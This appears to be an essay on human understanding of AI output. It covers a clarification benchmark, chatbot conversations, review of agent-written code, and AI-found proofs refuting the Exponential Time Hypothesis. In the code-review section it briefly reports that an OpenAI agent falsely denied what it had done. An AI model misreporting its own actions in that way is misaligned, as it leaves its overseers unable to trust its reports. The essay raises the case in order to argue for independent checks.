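Shaikh and colleagues built a benchmark, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening requests in the WildChat logs. A small model trained on the logs predicted how each user would continue after the assistant's reply. The model under test had to ask a clarifying question if the user was predicted to correct or clarify something, and a follow-up question if the user was predicted to build on the reply. It had to answer the remaining requests without asking anything.

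Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored below the 33% that the researchers give for random choice, averaging 23%. They were right on 96% of the requests that needed no question and 2% of the others, so they almost never asked anything. When their predictor expected a question to be useful, the researchers added an instruction to ask one, and a small Llama model's score rose to 54%.

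The benchmark's correct answers are predictions of what users would do, not judgments about what would have helped them. "What causes tailbone pain?" counts as needing a clarifying question, although many people would be content with a list of causes. The predictor was also weak, scoring 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, the researchers kept only requests on which it was confident and right. The improved Llama model probably benefited from using the same kind of predictor that set the correct answers.

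All these models are now old. GPT-5.5 also seldom asked for clarification in the tile puzzle, which suggests that newer models still tend to go ahead without asking. However, a puzzle is a poor substitute for counts from ordinary chats.

### Errors that users let pass

Reading conversations turn by turn can show things that counting misses. *Seeking common ground with a conversational chatbot* (Dombi, Sydorenko and Timpe-Laughlin, 2025) analysed 96 English conversations between 32 Hungarian students and Meta's BlenderBot, a chatbot much weaker than current models. Each student talked to it on three consecutive days, and their only task was to get to know it.

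Many students treated the conversations as a shared history. On the second day, nine of the 32 opened by referring to the day before, with questions such as "how's nursing school?" The average conversation also grew from 30 turns on the first day to 39 on the third.

Some students tested whether the chatbot remembered what it had told them. One student recalled the chatbot saying it disliked snakes and asked it to confirm this. It replied that it loved snakes and kept several as pets. When the student asked again, it said it was not a fan of snakes, and the student left.

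Another student was talking about football when the chatbot called the Italian club Juventus its favourite team in the National Football League, the American football competition. The student answered "Yes" and left after the chatbot's next message. Dombi and colleagues infer that the student knew the conversation had stopped making sense. If so, the student had noticed the error and no longer thought it worth correcting. Software that counts acknowledgements as signs of shared understanding would still count this "yes".

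A third student asked the chatbot, "Cat got your tongue?" It answered that it was very angry with its cat. The student took this for a joke and praised it, but the chatbot kept complaining about the cat until the student gave up. For one turn, the student believed they both understood the idiom, and only the chatbot's next reply revealed that they didn't. A one-shot explanation would have ended before that reply, so the student would not have noticed the misunderstanding.

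The researchers interpret sudden endings as a refusal to keep building common ground with a partner that doesn't contribute. Their examples fit this interpretation, but most conversations on each day ended without a goodbye (25, 22 and 21 of the 32), and the students had assigned time slots in an office. Some students may have run out of time or seen no reason to say goodbye to a machine.

### Approvals in code review

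Records of code review contain even less evidence of understanding than chats do. They show who approved a change, how quickly, and whether anyone later reversed it. A quick approval can come from an expert who understood the change or from someone who read only the title. A change that nobody reverses may still be faulty. If the payment agent's code makes the bank discard genuine purchases, the shop might lose orders for months before anyone traces the losses to the change.

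A company could learn more by asking reviewers to predict the results of code changes they have already approved, half written by agents and half by colleagues. Less accurate predictions for the agents' changes would suggest that reviewers understood them less well when approving them. Without the colleagues' changes for comparison, a low score might mean only that reviewers forget code or have always approved changes they half understood. The agents' and colleagues' changes would need to be similar in size and difficulty, because companies don't assign tasks to agents at random.

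Asking the agent is no substitute for such a check. OpenAI said that one of its agents had falsely denied what it had done, ABC News reported in October 2026.

### A proof that a computer checked first

In mathematics, people can be nearly certain that a result is true before they understand why. A prominent case from October 2026 concerns 3-SAT, a problem that can be described with a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The problem is to find out whether some setting of the switches satisfies every rule.

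With *n* switches there are 2^*n* settings, so trying them all soon becomes impossible as *n* grows. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that no method avoids this kind of growth. If it is true, there is a fixed number *c* greater than 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time of at least 2^(*cn*). Many results about the difficulty of other problems assume the hypothesis.

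OpenAI announced an AI's proof that it is false on 26 October. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow described the result two days later on the blog Computational Complexity, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For *n* switches and *m* rules, the AI's algorithm takes time

(*n* + *m*)^O(1) × 2^O(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*))

where O(...) means "at most a constant times". The first factor grows slowly enough to ignore here. In the second, *n* is multiplied by log log *n* / √(log *n*), which shrinks towards 0 as *n* grows. With logarithms to base 2, it is about 0.66 when *n* is 2^100 and about 0.13 when *n* is 2^10,000. Whatever value of *c* someone proposes, the algorithm eventually needs less time than 2^(*cn*), so the hypothesis is false.

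OpenAI also published a Lean version of the proof, with a slightly weaker bound. Lean is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Fortnow wrote that he had not verified the proof himself but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen discusses an AI proof that goes beyond a theorem he published in 2016. He too presumes the proof is correct, since there is supposedly a Lean version, but expects to need some time to digest it.

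The first version of OpenAI's refutation was close to useless as an explanation. OpenAI had asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the effort to understand and check it, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. The Chinese news article *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that Impagliazzo called what OpenAI sent them completely unreadable, and that the team produced a clearer version before the announcement.

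An internal Claude model had meanwhile found its own algorithm on 16 October, without human input. Anthropic's researchers worked with Claude to improve the presentation and published the result as *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). According to the paper's web page, the proof has been formalised in Lean. The page also carries the label "Human understanding: some parts". The label is a self-report, but it is useful because it separates how sure people are of a result from how well they understand it. A company could label code changes in a similar way, so that colleagues don't assume somebody understands the code just because it passes a test.

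### How people came to understand the proof

Even before AI, people could check every step of a proof without understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that as a new graduate student in 1985 he spent many hours checking a handwritten proof line by line. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it instead of the details, he had none. He says he really understood the result only years later, when he helped write a different proof of it.

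Something similar happened with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but much faster. By the time Fortnow wrote about OpenAI's proof, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler one. Both gave up the best possible bounds to make the argument easier to follow, and Fortnow recommended starting with O'Donnell's to understand it. The speed is a little misleading, because Williams's team had already made OpenAI's proof more readable.

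A simpler proof demonstrates understanding in Clark and Schaefer's sense, and other experts can check it without asking the author of the original. It shows that O'Donnell and Kintali understood why the hypothesis fails, but not that their readers did.

The explanations then reached more people. On 21 November, a blogger with a doctorate in physics gave a rough outline of the proof in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2026). The blogger had already written a post on what the hypothesis means for puzzles. A week later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported on an 18-page, self-contained proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass. Mazor and Pass say the main ideas are their own, but that they used ChatGPT extensively to study the problem, explore possible constructions and turn sketches into formal arguments.

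In Mazor and Pass's work, two experts learned with an interactive AI and then demonstrated what they had learned. Their work doesn't show how much the conversations contributed, because nobody knows what the two experts would have achieved with only the published papers. Unlike most users, they could also test what ChatGPT told them about a step by trying to prove it.

Other experts have had more trouble. *Even more on AI and math* describes an AI's solution to the author's open problem. He found the proof superficially well written but hard to read, with little intuition and a lot of notation. It seemed to him that the AI had kept going where most mathematicians would have stopped to look for something simpler. He still found it helpful to know the answer, because it told him which way the problem would turn out.

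A Lean proof does not explain the intuition behind it, so OpenAI has also tried publishing a separate explanation. Willison (2026) describes its release of solutions to ten long-standing problems, which included the model's reconstruction of how the proofs came together. The reconstruction is based on reasoning that OpenAI did not publish, so readers can check the proofs but not whether the reconstruction is faithful to how the model found them.

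### What certainty about a result leaves open

Once Lean has accepted a proof, someone still has to check that the formal statement means what people take it to mean. Stefan Szeider did this in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that OpenAI's Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, with the weaker bound. He also worked out that the algorithm that achieves the main bound tries every setting whenever the input has fewer than 2^131071 switches and rules, which OpenAI's paper does not state. That number has 39,457 digits, so no computer could store an input large enough for the new method to save time.

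This doesn't affect the proof, because the hypothesis concerns what happens as *n* grows without limit. But it matters a great deal to an engineer who hears that an AI has found a faster way to solve 3-SAT, which is used in chip design and scheduling. Fortnow also points out that the algorithm brings nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, and that results that assumed the hypothesis have lost their support but may still be true. A reader who knew only that the proof had passed its check could get all of this wrong.

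Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had argued a month earlier that understanding is the purpose of mathematical work. In their declaration, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can now solve major problems but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight, which other mathematicians then developed through talks, discussions and simplifications until students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists object that AI companies often rush to announce solutions, leaving no time for a proper write-up.

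In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages that no single mathematician can fully absorb. He expects groups of mathematicians to work together to interpret what AI systems produce, as they already do with some human work.

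Nguyen is right that understanding can be spread over many people, and the months after the refutation seem to support this. But such a group needs members who understand their own part and can tell when a colleague doesn't. People tend to feel that they understand something when they hear that experts do, so a field in which everyone relies on someone else's understanding could feel to its members like one that works well.

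The Exponential Time Hypothesis also received an unusual amount of attention. It was famous, its refutation affected many other results, and the people who had proposed it were available to study the proof. OpenAI had released 712 papers on a single day earlier that month, and Fortnow mentions complaints about how badly they were written. Several experts are unlikely to compete to give the clearest explanation of most of those papers, or of most code changes. The payment reviewer usually works alone, with a description and perhaps ten minutes.

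Nobody tested the readers of these proofs, so it is also unclear how many now understand why the hypothesis is false. A researcher could give some graduate students OpenAI's paper and others O'Donnell's, then ask both groups which steps would fail if one assumption changed. That would show whether students also learn more from the version that experts find clearer.
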